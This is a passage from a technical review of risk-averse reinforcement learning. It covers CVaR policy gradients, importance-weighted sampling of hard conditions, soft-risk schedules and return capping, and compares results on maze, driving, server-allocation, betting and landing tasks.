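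The update also uses an intermediate quantile, with $\beta = 0.2$. An episode counts as bad if its return is below either the original α-quantile or the β-quantile of episodes from the current sampler, whichever is higher. At $\alpha = 0.01$, fitting only to the true tail would at first use about 4 of the 400 episodes, while the intermediate quantile provides about 80. The threshold falls as the sampler gets better at finding bad conditions. If each fit were perfect, the threshold would move from the worst 20% to the worst 4%, then reach the 1% tail at the next update. Bardou and colleagues changed the risk level gradually for the same purpose, but this threshold adapts to the returns instead of following a schedule.

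Every context must also stay possible under every allowed $\phi$. This requirement, called *constant support*, rules out a guard probability of exactly 1 and keeps the weights finite. Greenberg and colleagues use it to prove that GCVaR's bias and convergence results still hold with the sampler. In code, capping the guard probability at 0.95 can be enough.

Finally, they clip the weights to between 1/5 and 5. The upper limit stops one unusual episode from dominating an update. The lower limit introduces bias whenever the sampler works well, because a perfect tail sampler would give every episode a weight of $\alpha$, far below 1/5.

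We can work out the size of this bias for a maze policy that always takes the short path. All of its tail episodes have a guard, and their average fee is about 76, so the fitted sampler has a guard probability close to 1 and a mean fee of 76. The correct weight for an episode with a fee of 150 is then 0.03, and clipping raises it to 0.2. Averaged over the tail, the clipped update from these episodes penalises the guard about five times too heavily. It still pushes the policy away from the guard, but it gives other kinds of failure too little relative weight. The convergence proof doesn't cover this effect because it uses unclipped weights.

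A different formula for the weights would avoid most of the need for clipping. If 20% of the batch comes from $D_{\phi_0}$ and 80% from $D_\phi$, we can treat the whole batch as a sample from the mixture and use

$$w = \frac{D_{\phi_0}(C)}{0.2\,D_{\phi_0}(C) + 0.8\,D_\phi(C)}.$$

This weight never exceeds 5 and adds no bias. In the example with a guard probability of 0.75, the weights become 0.31 and 2.2 instead of 0.27 and 3.2. Even a guard probability of 1 would be harmless, because the reference episodes without a guard would get a weight of 5. We would try this before clipping.

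### How many reference episodes the quantile needs

The reference episodes also supply the quantile for the policy gradient, and here 80 is a small number. At $\alpha = 0.01$, the estimate is simply the worst of the 80 returns. There is a 45% chance that none of them belongs to the true 1% tail. The table shows which quantile the estimate really represents, assuming continuous returns:

| Task | Reference episodes | Target level | Return used as the estimate | True level in 90% of batches |
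|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guarded Maze | 80 | 5% | 4th worst | 1.7% to 9.4% |
| Driving | 80 | 1% | Worst | 0.06% to 3.7% |
| Server allocation | 200 | 1% | 2nd worst | 0.2% to 2.3% |

An error in the threshold is less damaging than a wrong baseline, because the same threshold both selects the episodes and serves as the baseline. If the threshold is actually the 3% quantile, the expected update is the 3% CVaR gradient multiplied by 3. The risk level the policy trains for and the step size therefore both vary from batch to batch.

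The relative error in the level is roughly $1/\sqrt{k}$, where $k$ is the expected number of reference episodes in the tail. Reducing it to 25% takes 16 such episodes, which means 320 reference episodes in total at $\alpha = 0.05$ and 1,600 at $\alpha = 0.01$. If the policy changes slowly, combining reference returns from several recent batches reduces the number of new episodes needed per batch. Another option is the weighted quantile of Tamar and colleagues, which uses the whole batch, although Greenberg and colleagues found that relying on reference episodes made the estimate more stable.

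### How well the sampler finds the tail

Greenberg and colleagues first tested the sampler without a policy. The sampler drew the context, a number between 0 and 1, from a beta distribution whose mean it could adjust. The distribution was initially uniform, and the return was the number itself. For $\alpha = 0.1$, the true CVaR is 0.05. With 1,000 samples per update and $\beta = 0.5$, the average sample reached about 0.05 within two updates and stayed there.

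A sampler can match the tail's average without matching its distribution. The true tail is uniform between 0 and 0.1, so 1% of it lies below 0.001. By our calculation, the beta distribution with mean 0.05 in the sampler's family puts 55% of its samples below 0.001 and 14% above 0.1. The weights correct for this, but uneven weights waste some of the data.

In the driving task, the average return of the sampled episodes stayed reasonably close to the policy's 1% CVaR for most of training, even as both changed. The sampler did this by choosing more turns and emergency brakes. The sampler's parameters also show which conditions are currently dangerous for the policy. In the maze, the average return quickly reached the 5% CVaR.

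The sampler did not work well in the server task. Ideally, nearly every sampled episode would contain exactly one surge, but the sampler's binomial distribution can't make surges common without also producing episodes with several. At best, about 37% of episodes have exactly one surge, another 37% have none, and 26% have more than one.

Values of $\beta$ from 0.05 to 0.3 gave similar test returns in the maze and in driving, but 0.3 failed in the server task, where the average sampled return stayed near the ordinary mean. A simplified calculation suggests why. It assumes that one ordinary episode in 72 has a surge, that those episodes are always the worst, and that the others differ only by noise.

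With $\beta = 0.3$, the first update raises the share of episodes with a surge from 1.4% to 4.6%. Most of the worst 30% still have no surge, and after weighting they dominate the fit, so the share settles at 5%. With $\beta = 0.2$ it rises to 6.9%, then 9.1%, and passes 60% at the eighth update. If a fraction $p_0$ of ordinary episodes have the rare condition, the share stalls whenever $\beta$ is above

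$$\frac{2\sqrt{p_0}}{1+\sqrt{p_0}},$$

or 0.21 in this case. The calculation ignores noise and clipping, so it is only a rough guide, but it suggests using a smaller $\beta$ when the dangerous condition is rare and either present or absent.

To measure how much more data the method uses, Greenberg and colleagues count the episodes strictly below the quantile. They also calculate the *effective sample size*, $(\sum w_i)^2/\sum w_i^2$, which is the number of equally weighted episodes that would give the same accuracy. They plot both over training but don't quote a typical gain. The method used more than a fraction $\alpha$ of each batch, even late in training, when this was due only to the sampler.

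For the short-path policy in the maze, we estimate that with guards in nearly every episode and a mean fee of 76, about 56% of sampled episodes fall in the tail, compared with 5% under ordinary sampling. Because the correct weights are uneven, the effective sample size is about 37% of the sampled episodes. This is roughly seven times the ordinary figure, while perfect tail sampling would give 20 times.

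### When the method doesn't apply

The trainer needs control over the environment conditions. Simulators usually allow this, as do some physical experiments. Greenberg and colleagues give the example of collecting driving data at more dangerous hours of the day. A fixed log of past episodes can be reweighted, but it can't supply new bad episodes.

The trainer also needs to know the original distribution. If guards are really present in 30% of episodes but $\phi_0$ sets the rate at 20%, the weights will correct the samples to the wrong distribution.

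Sometimes the context affects only part of the return, or stops affecting it during training. For example, once the maze policy avoids the short path, guards no longer affect its returns. Greenberg and colleagues report that the sampler then gradually returned to the original distribution. This is the right behaviour because any remaining bad episodes come from the policy's own choices or the noise in its movements, and changing the guard probability can't make them more common.

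Sampling harder conditions more often doesn't necessarily prevent blindness to success. The CVaR policy gradient still uses only episodes with returns at or below the quantile, so it can leave out successful episodes whichever conditions the trainer samples.

### Hard examples and hard tasks

Supervised learning has a simpler version of the problem. *Adaptive Sampling for Stochastic Risk-Averse Learning* (2019), by Curi, Levy, Jegelka and Krause, trains models on the examples with the highest losses. The paper describes ordinary mini-batch training for CVaR as rejection sampling, because it draws examples and then ignores those with losses below the threshold. The paper instead uses a sampler that learns to pick examples from the tail while the model trains. The method needs no simulator, because a supervised model doesn't affect how often each example occurs and the trainer can pick any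 stored example again.

*Meta-reinforcement learning* is closer to the maze. It trains a policy to adapt quickly to a new task without being told which task it faces. *Train Hard, Fight Easy* (Greenberg et al., 2023) averages the returns within each task and then maximises the mean over the worst $\alpha$ fraction of tasks. This objective does not account for how returns vary within a task. Suppose tasks differ in whether a guard is present, and the fee varies between episodes. The short path then has an average return of −22 in guarded tasks, so its 5% CVaR is −22 over tasks, compared with −66 over whole episodes.

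In return, the gradient is easier to estimate. Changing the policy affects how well each task goes but not how often it occurs, so the probability of the tail tasks stays fixed. Greenberg, Chechik and colleagues prove that any baseline that doesn't depend on the policy parameters therefore leaves the gradient unbiased, which allows the use of standard methods such as PPO. The update also includes every episode from a bad task, even the successful ones. In the maze, we expect long-path episodes with a guard present to enter the gradient and count as better than average.

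CVaR-ML and RoML both optimize this objective. CVaR-ML samples tasks normally and discards all but the worst, while RoML uses the cross-entropy method to choose hard tasks more often. Both improved the CVaR in a navigation problem. In several simulated control problems, CVaR-ML failed to learn at all, while RoML consistently made the returns more robust. Those problems therefore required giving the policy more experience of hard tasks as well as removing the baseline bias.

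## Lowering the risk level gradually during training

GCVaR stalls when the worst $\alpha$ fraction of episodes all fail with the same return. One remedy is to train on more of the batch. *Soft risk*, which Greenberg and colleagues introduced alongside their cross-entropy sampler, starts with a risk level of 1, where the objective is the ordinary mean, and lowers it to the target $\alpha$.

### The soft-risk rule

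At update $m$ of $M$, the policy gradient uses the level

$$\alpha'_m = \max\left(\alpha,\ 1 - (1-\alpha)\,\frac{m}{\rho M}\right),$$

where $\rho$ is the fraction of training over which the level falls. Greenberg and colleagues set $\rho$ to 0.8. In the Guarded Maze, with $\alpha = 0.05$ and $M = 250$, the level drops by 0.00475 per update and reaches the target at update 200:

| Update | Risk level | Tail episodes in a batch of 400 |
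|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.995 | 398 |
| 21 | 0.90 | 360 |
| 100 | 0.525 | 210 |
| 170 | 0.19 | 77 |
| 200 to 250 | 0.05 | 20 |

Over the whole run, about 43% of the episodes fall in the tail, compared with 5% for GCVaR.

Suppose that 360 of the 400 episodes wander and return −32, and the other 40 take the long path and return 2. At $\alpha = 0.05$, all 20 tail episodes return −32, which is also the quantile, so the gradient is zero. At $\alpha = 0.95$, the tail has 380 episodes and the quantile is 2. Each wandering episode is now 34 points below the quantile, so the update pushes the policy away from wandering. The successful episodes still have zero weight, but they raise the quantile that the failures are compared with.

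This works only while the level is above the share of tied failures. The level drops below 0.9 after 21 updates, so a policy behind a 0.9-tail barrier has to improve within those updates or the gradient vanishes again. In general, a $\beta$-tail barrier leaves $\rho M(1-\beta)/(1-\alpha)$ updates, which is 105 for $\beta = 0.5$. The share of failures then has to keep falling by about half a percentage point per update to stay below the level.

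At the start of training, the maze is easier than the 0.9 example because only about 20% of episodes reach neither the target nor the guard. This leaves about 168 updates. The 90% barrier in the GCVaR run developed later.

### Why the level stays fixed at the end

While the risk level is above $\alpha$, the update follows the gradient of a different objective, and larger batches don't remove this bias. The bias disappears once the level reaches $\alpha$, so the last 20% of training (50 updates in the maze) optimises the intended CVaR.

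Greenberg and colleagues prove convergence only for this final phase, because their proof requires a fixed objective. They take the policy the schedule produces as the starting point, so the theorem doesn't show that the schedule leads to a good one. The final phase is also the noisiest because it has the fewest tail episodes, and better sampling helps most there.

They ran validation episodes every ten updates and reported the policy with the best validation CVaR, so it doesn't have to come from the final phase. In the maze run that used the schedule without the sampler, the best policy came from early in training.

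### EPOpt, an earlier method with one switch

In *EPOpt*, Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues (2016) changed the risk level only once. They wanted a controller that would still work when a real robot differed from its simulation. For each update, they drew 240 simulated models from a distribution, ran one episode on each, and applied trust-region policy optimization to only the worst fraction $\epsilon$ of episodes by return.

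The stated objective was the average return on the worst models. But with only one episode per model, the selection also includes episodes that went badly by chance, so in practice the objective is close to CVaR over whole episodes.

They found that learning was unstable if they used a small $\epsilon$ from the beginning. They argued that penalising poor episodes restricts the early exploration needed to find good ones, so they trained with $\epsilon = 1$ first and then switched to the target $\epsilon$. In the experiment below, they switched after 100 of 200 updates. The task was to make a simulated one-legged robot hop forward, and the models differed in torso mass, ground friction, joint damping and inertia.

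| $\epsilon$ after the switch | Mean return | 10th percentile | 5th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 3,224 | 1,354 | 1,198 |
| 0.5 | 3,122 | 1,196 | 984 |
| 0.2 | 3,097 | 1,833 | 1,527 |
| 0.1 | 3,063 | 2,848 | 1,618 |
| 0.05 | 2,889 | 2,633 | 1,662 |

Switching to 0.1 more than doubled the 10th percentile and lowered the mean by 5%. Going further to 0.05 barely changed the 5th percentile and lowered both the mean and the 10th percentile, perhaps because it left only 12 episodes per update. The 0.5 policy did worse than the risk-neutral one on all three measures, which suggests the differences are fairly noisy.

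This is good evidence that a late switch can produce a robust policy, but it doesn't measure the benefit of the switch, because every run in the table with $\epsilon$ below 1 used a late switch. Hopping is also a favourable case, since a robust way of hopping is probably a modification of the ordinary way. The long path in the maze was not such a modification, and a risk-neutral warm start failed there.

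### Later schedules and adaptive levels

*CVaR Deep Optimal Stopping* (Jeong and Hong, 2026) uses almost the same rule as soft risk, with a warm-up. The level stays at 1 for a while, falls linearly to the target, and then stays there. The main task is to choose which of ten dates to exercise a financial option on. The option pays the amount by which the highest price among several assets exceeds 100.

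If all the assets start at 110, exercising at once always pays 10, so a policy that does this has a flat tail. Waiting is much better. With 20 assets, their method averaged about 42 over the worst fifth of outcomes, and none of its ten training runs collapsed into exercising almost immediately. Plain CVaR policy gradients averaged about 32 because some of their runs did.

This is consistent with the argument for soft risk, but it doesn't show how much the schedule contributed. The method's gradient also uses the payoff on every date, including dates the policy didn't choose, which is possible because exercising an option doesn't affect asset prices. GCVaR can't use such information in a maze. Jeong and Hong tested their method without the schedule, but they note that removing it also changed which return in the batch served as the quantile, so the test doesn't isolate the schedule's effect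 either.

Both of these schedules depend only on the update number, but other methods choose the level from what happens during training. *Curiosity & Entropy Driven Unsupervised RL in Multiple Environments* (2024) trains a policy to explore a class of environments and applies CVaR to a measure of how well the policy explores. It replaces the constant $\alpha$ of an earlier method with one that decreases as training progresses. The reasoning is that the policy masters easy cases first and should then concentrate on harder ones. *DRL-ORA* (2023) adapts the risk level online in distributional RL. Part of its derivation involves finding the most demanding level at which a CVaR still meets a target.

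*Automatic Risk Adaptation in Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2021) adapts the risk level for a different reason. In its experiments with varying wind, the choice of $\alpha$ had a large effect on failures, and the best value was hard to identify in advance. It concludes that $\alpha$ should change with current conditions, like wind strength. Such a policy may be useful, but unlike soft risk, it does not aim to maximise CVaR at one chosen level.

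Greenberg and colleagues call their schedule a heuristic and leave an adaptive version to future work. We suggest a simple version, though we know of no test of it. It would measure the share of episodes tied at the lowest common return and keep the risk level at least 0.05 above that share. With 400 episodes, the standard error of the share is at most 0.025, so the margin covers two standard errors. If failures never became rarer, the risk level would stop falling, and the person running the training would see the problem. The rule would address only flat tails, which are not soft risk's only weakness.

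### How a risk-neutral start favours the short path

At a level of 1, the objective is the mean return, which is highest on the short path. In the earlier round figures for the maze, the short path returns 10 without a guard and the long path returns 2. With these figures, the short path has the higher CVaR until the level falls to 0.8 at update 42.

The gradient doesn't reverse at that point if the policy already takes the short path nearly every time, because CVaR can have a local maximum at each end of the range of mixes between two routes. For a fixed threshold, the average shortfall of a policy that mixes the routes is linear in the share of each. In its maximum form, CVaR is the highest of many such lines, one for each threshold, so it can dip in the middle of the range.

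At a risk level of 0.5, CVaR is −2.8 for a policy that always takes the short path and 2 for one that always takes the long path. For a policy that takes the long path 40% of the time, it is about −4. The CVaR of a policy that almost always takes the short path therefore falls as the policy starts to explore the better, longer path.

If most episodes take the short path without meeting a guard, the quantile used as the threshold is 10. The long path always falls 8 points below that, while the short path falls 6.4 points below it on average, so the gradient pushes the policy towards the short path. It starts to push towards the long path only once the risk level has fallen to about 0.19, around update 171 of 250. By then the policy may have stopped trying the long path.

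A lower starting level might avoid this. At the start of the maze run, about 70% of episodes take the short path, 10% take the long path and 20% wander. About 31% of episodes return less than 2: the 20% that wander and the 11% that lose more than 8 points to a guard. Any level between about 0.31 and 0.4 therefore puts the quantile at 2, so wandering and large losses to guards count against the policy but the long path doesn't. A schedule that started at 0.35 would favour the long path immediately, without controlling the guards. This calculation ignores noise in the number of steps, and we don't know of anyone who has tried such a schedule.

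### Combining the schedule with hard conditions

Greenberg and colleagues deal with the side effect by sampling dangerous conditions more often. Their full algorithm, *CeSoR* (cross-entropy soft risk), repeats the following steps:

1. Run a batch of reference episodes and episodes from the cross-entropy sampler, with importance weights.
2. Update the sampler, with the target $\alpha$ as its goal from the first update onwards.
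3. Lower the soft level $\alpha'$ according to the schedule, and estimate the $\alpha'$-quantile from the reference episodes.
4. Make a weighted GCVaR update at the level $\alpha'$.

A low return can come from bad conditions or bad actions. GCVaR selects episodes by their returns, so it selects both kinds. CeSoR at first selects mainly by conditions, so the policy gradient reflects the difference between good and bad choices when a guard is likely. It concentrates on low returns only later. Greenberg and colleagues say that the sampler thus preserves the risk aversion that the schedule would otherwise lose.

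We think this explanation is incomplete, because the importance weights are meant to cancel the sampler's effect. With exact weights and a risk level of 1, the expected gradient is the ordinary risk-neutral one, however many guards the batch contains. The sampler can reduce the noise in that gradient, but the short path is no worse on average.

Clipping the weights may supply the missing risk aversion. Suppose the sampler has settled on a guard probability of 0.95 and a mean fee of 76, close to the short path's tail. Clipping then cuts the weight of an episode without a guard from 16 to 5, and raises the weight of an episode with a very large fee from nearly zero to 0.2. We estimate that this increases the short path's average fee in the weighted batch from 6.4 points to about 14. The advantage of its fewer steps shrinks from 8 points to about 5. The clipped gradient would therefore favour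 the long path even at a risk level of 1.

If this is right, the unbiased mixture weights we preferred to clipping earlier could cause CeSoR to lose the long path. Running CeSoR with each kind of weight would settle this. Until then, we would keep the clipping when using the full schedule, or combine unbiased weights with a lower starting level.

### The four-way comparison in the maze

To separate the two components, Greenberg and colleagues trained four versions in the maze, each for 250 updates of 400 episodes:

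| Version | Sampler | Schedule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCVaR | No | No | Avoids the guard but doesn't reach the target |
| CeR | Yes | No | Ignores successful episodes, as GCVaR does |
| SoR | No | Yes | Sees long-path episodes but prefers the short path |
| CeSoR | Yes | Yes | Learns the long path |

The CeR result confirms that harder conditions alone don't prevent blindness to success. SoR has the opposite problem, because its schedule brings long-path episodes into the gradient while the objective still favours the short path. By the time the risk level was low enough to discourage the short path, the policy had stopped taking the long one, as expected from the calculation with the two local maxima.

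CeSoR's 5% CVaR of −7 corresponds to reaching the target in 23 steps, so even its bad episodes are consistent with a slow trip along the safe route.

### Whether the schedule locks in the risk-neutral policy

Mead and colleagues object that soft risk can leave a policy stuck at the risk-neutral optimum when the policy with the best CVaR is very different. The SoR run supports this objection, since it used only the schedule and lost the safe route. CeSoR avoids the problem, but only by adding a component that requires control over the environment.

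They didn't test soft risk or CeSoR, so the objection is supported only by the argument and the earlier ablation. Their maze would be a harder test. They removed the limit of 32 on step penalties, so an agent that wanders for a whole episode loses about 160 points.

In the original maze, wandering has a better 5% CVaR than the short path, so a low risk level eventually pushes the policy off the short path even if it no longer takes the long one. With the limit removed, wandering is far worse than the short path's tail. A policy that no longer takes the long path then has nothing better to switch to, and we expect soft risk alone to keep it on the short path permanently. We don't know whether CeSoR would still find the long path.

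We would therefore use the schedule alone only when the safe policy is likely to be a modification of the risk-neutral one, as in hopping. The strategy labels recommended earlier make it easy to check for problems during training. If the safe strategy's share of episodes approaches zero while the risk level is still high, the schedule is removing behaviour that the policy will need at lower levels.

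### Following an erratic driver

The driving task tests CeSoR at $\alpha = 0.01$. The policy observes the leader's relative position and speed every half second and chooses to accelerate, decelerate, steer left, steer right or carry on. It loses points for falling too far behind, leaving the lane or the road, changing speed abruptly, or getting in front of the leader. Greenberg and colleagues added a penalty of 5 for every step in which the cars overlap.

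Each method was trained for 500 updates of 400 episodes, with episodes gradually lengthened from 6 to 30 seconds. CeSoR's CVaR cost was 28% lower than that of the baselines (the ordinary, risk-neutral policy gradient and GCVaR). It kept a safer distance than the risk-neutral policy, used the accelerator and brake less often, and avoided the rare collisions. GCVaR stayed too far back, and its CVaR was worse than the risk-neutral policy's.

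GCVaR more likely fails here because of noise, since only about three of the 400 episodes in each batch have non-zero weight. Exact ties among the worst returns are probably not the cause, because returns depend on continuous distances and speeds. CeSoR uses many more episodes early on, when the policy has to learn basic driving, and its sampler then provides more emergency brakes and turns.

### Allocating servers

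In the server task, each server handles one request per second on average. Three requests normally arrive per second, and a surge suddenly doubles the rate, which then declines over several minutes. The policy can add or remove one server per minute, up to ten servers in total. Greenberg and colleagues trained for 100 updates, again at $\alpha = 0.01$, and started with episodes a quarter of the full length.

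| Method | Usual number of servers | Response to a surge |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy gradient | 4 | Adds servers |
| GCVaR | 8 | None, since it always has 8 |
| CeSoR | 5 | Adds servers |

CeSoR's CVaR cost was 44% lower than the ordinary policy gradient's and 17% lower than GCVaR's. Its average cost was 7% higher than the ordinary policy gradient's and 33% lower than GCVaR's.

The penalty for running servers accounts for most of the last figure. Each server adds a penalty of 2 points per second, so eight servers add 57,600 points in a one-hour episode and five add 36,000. GCVaR found a safe policy, because eight servers can handle six requests per second without any warning, but it missed the lower-penalty strategy of keeping one spare server and adding more when the queue grows. CeSoR did better than GCVaR in episodes both with and without a surge.

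This result is somewhat surprising, given how poorly the sampler matched the tail in this task. It suggests that the sampler can help without being accurate. In separate runs on the driving and server tasks, the schedule-only and sampler-only versions both had a worse mean and CVaR than CeSoR, so combining the schedule and the sampler also helps outside the maze.

### Training runs and tuning

Greenberg and colleagues don't report how much the results vary between training runs. They answer the conference checklist's question about error bars over random seeds by pointing to the distribution of returns across test episodes. That distribution shows how one trained policy performs in different episodes, but a policy trained from another seed might behave differently.

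Such differences can be large for these methods. In the option task with 20 assets, plain CVaR policy gradients collapsed in three of Jeong and Hong's ten runs and trained normally in the other seven, so a single run of each method could easily have given the wrong ranking. Greenberg and colleagues repeated the driving and server training for their ablations and got only slightly different returns. This is reassuring, but the number of runs is still small.

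We are fairly confident in the maze result, because GCVaR's failure follows from the flat tail and other researchers have reproduced it. We are less confident in the percentages for driving and servers, because a 17% difference between two single runs could change noticeably with another seed.

The CeSoR experiments also used a learning rate chosen by hand for each task, with no description of how it was chosen. GCVaR's gradients are much noisier than CeSoR's, so GCVaR may need smaller steps, and a rate that suits CeSoR could put it at a disadvantage. A fairer comparison would tune the rate separately for each method with the same number of trial runs. It would also vary $\rho$ and include a single switch in risk level like EPOpt's, since none of the experiments show that a gradual decline works better than an abrupt one.

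## Using every episode by capping or reweighting rewards

Soft risk uses more of the batch in the gradient by raising the risk level. Mead and colleagues propose return capping, which uses the whole batch but replaces any return above a cap $C$ with $C$. An ordinary risk-neutral algorithm (PPO in their experiments) then maximises the mean of $\min(R, C)$.

### Why the right cap gives the right policy

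Let $\pi^*$ be the policy with the best CVaR, and set $C$ to its α-quantile. Write $Q_x$ for the quantile of a policy's returns at level $x$. The mean capped return is the average of the capped quantiles, which we can split at $\alpha$:

$$\mathbb{E}[\min(R,C)] = \int_0^\alpha \min(Q_x, C)\,dx + \int_\alpha^1 \min(Q_x, C)\,dx \;\le\; \alpha\,\text{CVaR}_\alpha + (1-\alpha)\,C.$$

Removing the cap from the first integral can only increase it, and turns it into $\alpha$ times the CVaR. The second integral is at most $(1-\alpha)C$, because its integrand never exceeds $C$. Both bounds are exact for $\pi^*$, since its quantiles are at most $C$ below level $\alpha$ and at least $C$ above it. So any other policy with an equally high capped mean must have an equally high CVaR. The proof doesn't require continuous returns.

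In the round figures for the Guarded Maze, the long path returns 2, so the right cap is 2. With this cap, the short path's unguarded episodes count as 2 instead of 10, and the short path's mean falls from 3.6 to −3.0, below the long path's 2. Any cap between 2 and about 8 gives the same ranking, so the cap doesn't have to be exact.

### Adjusting the reward at each step

PPO needs a reward at every step, so Mead and colleagues replace the reward at step $t$ with

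$$\min(R_t, C) - \min(R_{t-1}, C),$$

where $R_t$ is the total reward up to and including step $t$. These differences add up to the capped return. Their betting game gives a compact example. The player starts with 16 tokens and makes six bets, each with a 0.8 chance of winning the amount staked and a 0.2 chance of losing it. The reward is the number of tokens won or lost. In the episode below, the cap is 16:

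| Bet | Reward | Running total | Capped total | Adjusted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 16 tokens, won | +8 | 8 | 8 | +8 |
| 12 of 24, won | +12 | 20 | 16 | +8 |
| 18 of 36, lost | −18 | 2 | 2 | −14 |
| 9 of 18, won | +9 | 11 | 11 | +9 |
| 27 of 27, won | +27 | 38 | 16 | +5 |
| 0 of 54 | 0 | 38 | 16 | 0 |

The adjusted reward depends on the running total as well as on the action, so Mead and colleagues add that total to the state.

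*Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* derives the same per-step reward from dynamic programming. The older formulation gives a reward only at the end of the episode, and its only bounded solution is a value function that is zero everywhere, which carries no information. With the redistributed reward, repeated updates converge to the correct value function from any bounded starting point. The paper calls return capping heuristic, but the two rewards differ only with discounting, because the capped differences then no longer add up to the capped return. Mead and colleagues train with $\gamma = 0.99$, so their objective is slightly inaccurate in long episodes.

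### Choosing the cap during training

Nobody knows the best policy's quantile in advance. Mead and colleagues approximate it with the current policy's estimated quantile $\hat q$, smoothed over updates:

$$C \leftarrow C + \eta\,(\hat q - C).$$

With $\eta = 0.2$, an old cap of −50 and a new estimate of −30 give a new cap of −46. If the policy stayed the same, this smoothing would cut the variance of the cap to a ninth of the variance of a single-batch estimate. $\eta$ was 0.2 in the betting game and the mazes, 0.6 in a vehicle task, and 0.8 in Lunar Lander, where there is much less smoothing.

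The cap also has a floor, the *minimum cap* $C^M$, where it starts. The floor is valid if it doesn't exceed the best policy's quantile. Any policy's CVaR meets this condition, because it can't exceed the best CVaR, which can't exceed the best policy's quantile. Mead and colleagues suggest finding the CVaR of a policy that does nothing useful, such as never betting, and setting the floor slightly above it. This assumes that the raised floor is still valid, which is reasonable if the task has any worthwhile solution.

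### Whether capping really uses more data

Mead and colleagues present capping as more efficient because it discards nothing. The expected gradient doesn't support this explanation. For a fixed cap,

$$\mathbb{E}[\min(R,C)] = C - \mathbb{E}\left[(C-R)^+\right],$$

and the gradient of the right-hand side is $-\mathbb{E}[(C-R)^+ S]$. If $C$ is the current policy's quantile, this is exactly $\alpha$ times the CVaR gradient. Luo and Delage make the underlying point when they rewrite capping as the maximum form of CVaR with the threshold held at the best policy's quantile.

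The same is true within a single batch. Subtracting $C$ from every capped return as a baseline gives each episode above the cap a weight of zero and each episode below it a weight of $R - C$. These are GCVaR's weights, apart from the factor $\alpha$. So the extra episodes that capping keeps add no information by themselves.

Any gain has to come from other parts of the algorithm:

- PPO's value function learns from every episode, so it can act as the all-episode baseline we recommended for reducing noise. It also avoids the bias of CVaR-PPO, whose value function sees only tail episodes.
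- Each action gets credit only for adjusted rewards that come after it.
- The smoothed cap is steadier than a quantile from one batch.
- The minimum cap keeps the gradient alive when the tail is flat.

Per-step credit helps less when the cap is low. In the continuous maze of Mead and colleagues, which is the Guarded Maze without the limit on step penalties, an episode lasts up to 161 steps. With their lowest floor of −151, a wandering episode has an adjusted reward of zero for 151 steps and −1 for each of the last ten. Reaching the target early also gives an adjusted reward of zero, so its only benefit is avoiding those ten penalties. Discounting reduces their total to about 2 points at the start of the episode, so the signal is both weak and late.

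### The minimum cap works like a schedule

The gradient identity holds for any cap $C$. If a fraction $\alpha'$ of episodes fall at or below $C$, then $C$ is the $\alpha'$-quantile, and the expected update is $\alpha'$ times the gradient of CVaR at level $\alpha'$. A floor above the current quantile therefore raises the risk level, much as soft risk does.

Suppose 360 of 400 episodes wander and return −161, and the other 40 reach the target. At $\alpha = 0.05$, GCVaR's gradient is zero. With a floor of −151 on the cap, each wandering episode lies 10 points below the cap, and the effective risk level is 0.9. If only 40% of episodes wander, the level falls to 0.4. Once fewer than 5% wander, the quantile rises above the floor and the cap starts to follow it.

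Here the level falls because failures become rarer, rather than after a set number of updates. This is close to the adaptive rule we suggested for soft risk, but it requires knowing the return of the common failure instead of counting tied episodes. If many episodes tie at some other poor return above the floor, the cap settles at that return and the gradient can vanish again.

GCVaR could use this floor without capping by setting its threshold to the larger of $\hat q$ and $C^M$. This would take one extra line of code and give the same expected gradient up to a constant factor. Testing this version would show how much of the benefit comes from the floor alone, but we know of no such test.

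### Results in five tasks

Mead and colleagues compared return capping with GCVaR, CVaR-PPO and ordinary PPO. They chose tasks in which the risk-averse and risk-neutral policies clearly differ.

In the betting game, staking everything each time gives the best mean return, about 252 tokens, but loses all 16 tokens in 74% of episodes. In the vehicle task, the agent drives across a road network to a goal. The penalty for driving along a lane is always 7 or 8. For a highway it is usually 1 or 2, but it is 18 with probability 0.3. The discrete maze has a similar layout to the continuous one, with a 6-step path past the guard and a 14-step path around it.

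In Lunar Lander, the policy controls the engines of a landing craft. Landing on the right earns a bonus with mean 70 and standard deviation 100. The worst fifth of a normal distribution averages 1.4 standard deviations below the mean, so this bonus averages about −70 in the tail, and a risk-averse policy should land on the left.

| Task | $\alpha$ | Runs | Return capping | CVaR-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
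| Betting game | 0.2 | Not given | Best CVaR | Lower CVaR |
| Vehicle | 0.05 | 8 | Learns to reach the goal | Similar in 6 runs; 2 never learn to reach the goal |
| Continuous maze | 0.05 | 6 | 6 take the safe path | 2 take the safe path, 1 the short path, 3 never learn to reach the target |
| Discrete maze | 0.2 | Not given | Takes the safe path | Takes the safe path after about twice as many steps of training |
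| Lunar Lander | 0.2 | Not given | Lands on the left without undue caution | Lands on the left, but very cautiously |

GCVaR did worse. It learned to bet nothing in the betting game and took much longer to converge in the vehicle task. None of its six runs reached the target in the continuous maze, and it found no successful policy in Lunar Lander.

The continuous maze provides the strongest evidence. If capping and CVaR-PPO were equally reliable, all four failures would occur with CVaR-PPO by chance only about 3% of the time. The result also shows that a method can find the safe path without the limit on step penalties or control over the guards, which partly answers a question left open by soft risk.

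The two failures in eight vehicle runs are weaker evidence, since chance alone would put both among CVaR-PPO's runs 23% of the time. Mead and colleagues left these two runs out of their main plot, said so, and showed all eight in an appendix, where CVaR-PPO's average is much worse. The omission favours CVaR-PPO, so it doesn't exaggerate the advantage of capping. But a reader who looks only at the main plot would miss the failures, which matter most to anyone choosing a method for its reliability.

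In the vehicle task, the choice of minimum cap made little difference, and CVaR-PPO's six good runs learned about as fast as capping, so training a value function on all episodes was no great advantage there. In the continuous maze, three CVaR-PPO runs never learned to reach the target. A minimum cap should prevent that kind of failure, and we suspect it accounts for most of capping's success in that maze.

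This remains a guess because no experiment removes one component at a time. Mead and colleagues have published their code, and two more sets of maze runs would help considerably, one using capping without a floor and the other using CVaR-PPO with a floor.

### Why the correct cap did worst in the mazes

Mead and colleagues tried three floors in each task. The first was the best policy's quantile, which is the correct cap according to the proof. The second was the CVaR of the risk-neutral policy. The third was roughly the CVaR of a random policy or one that does nothing useful.

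| Task | Best policy's quantile | CVaR of risk-neutral policy | Do-nothing or random policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betting game | 16 | −16 | 0 |
| Vehicle | 27 | 6 | −256 |
| Continuous maze | −3.7 | −54 | −151 |
| Discrete maze | −4 | −40 | −90 |
| Lunar Lander | 270 | 200 | −128 |

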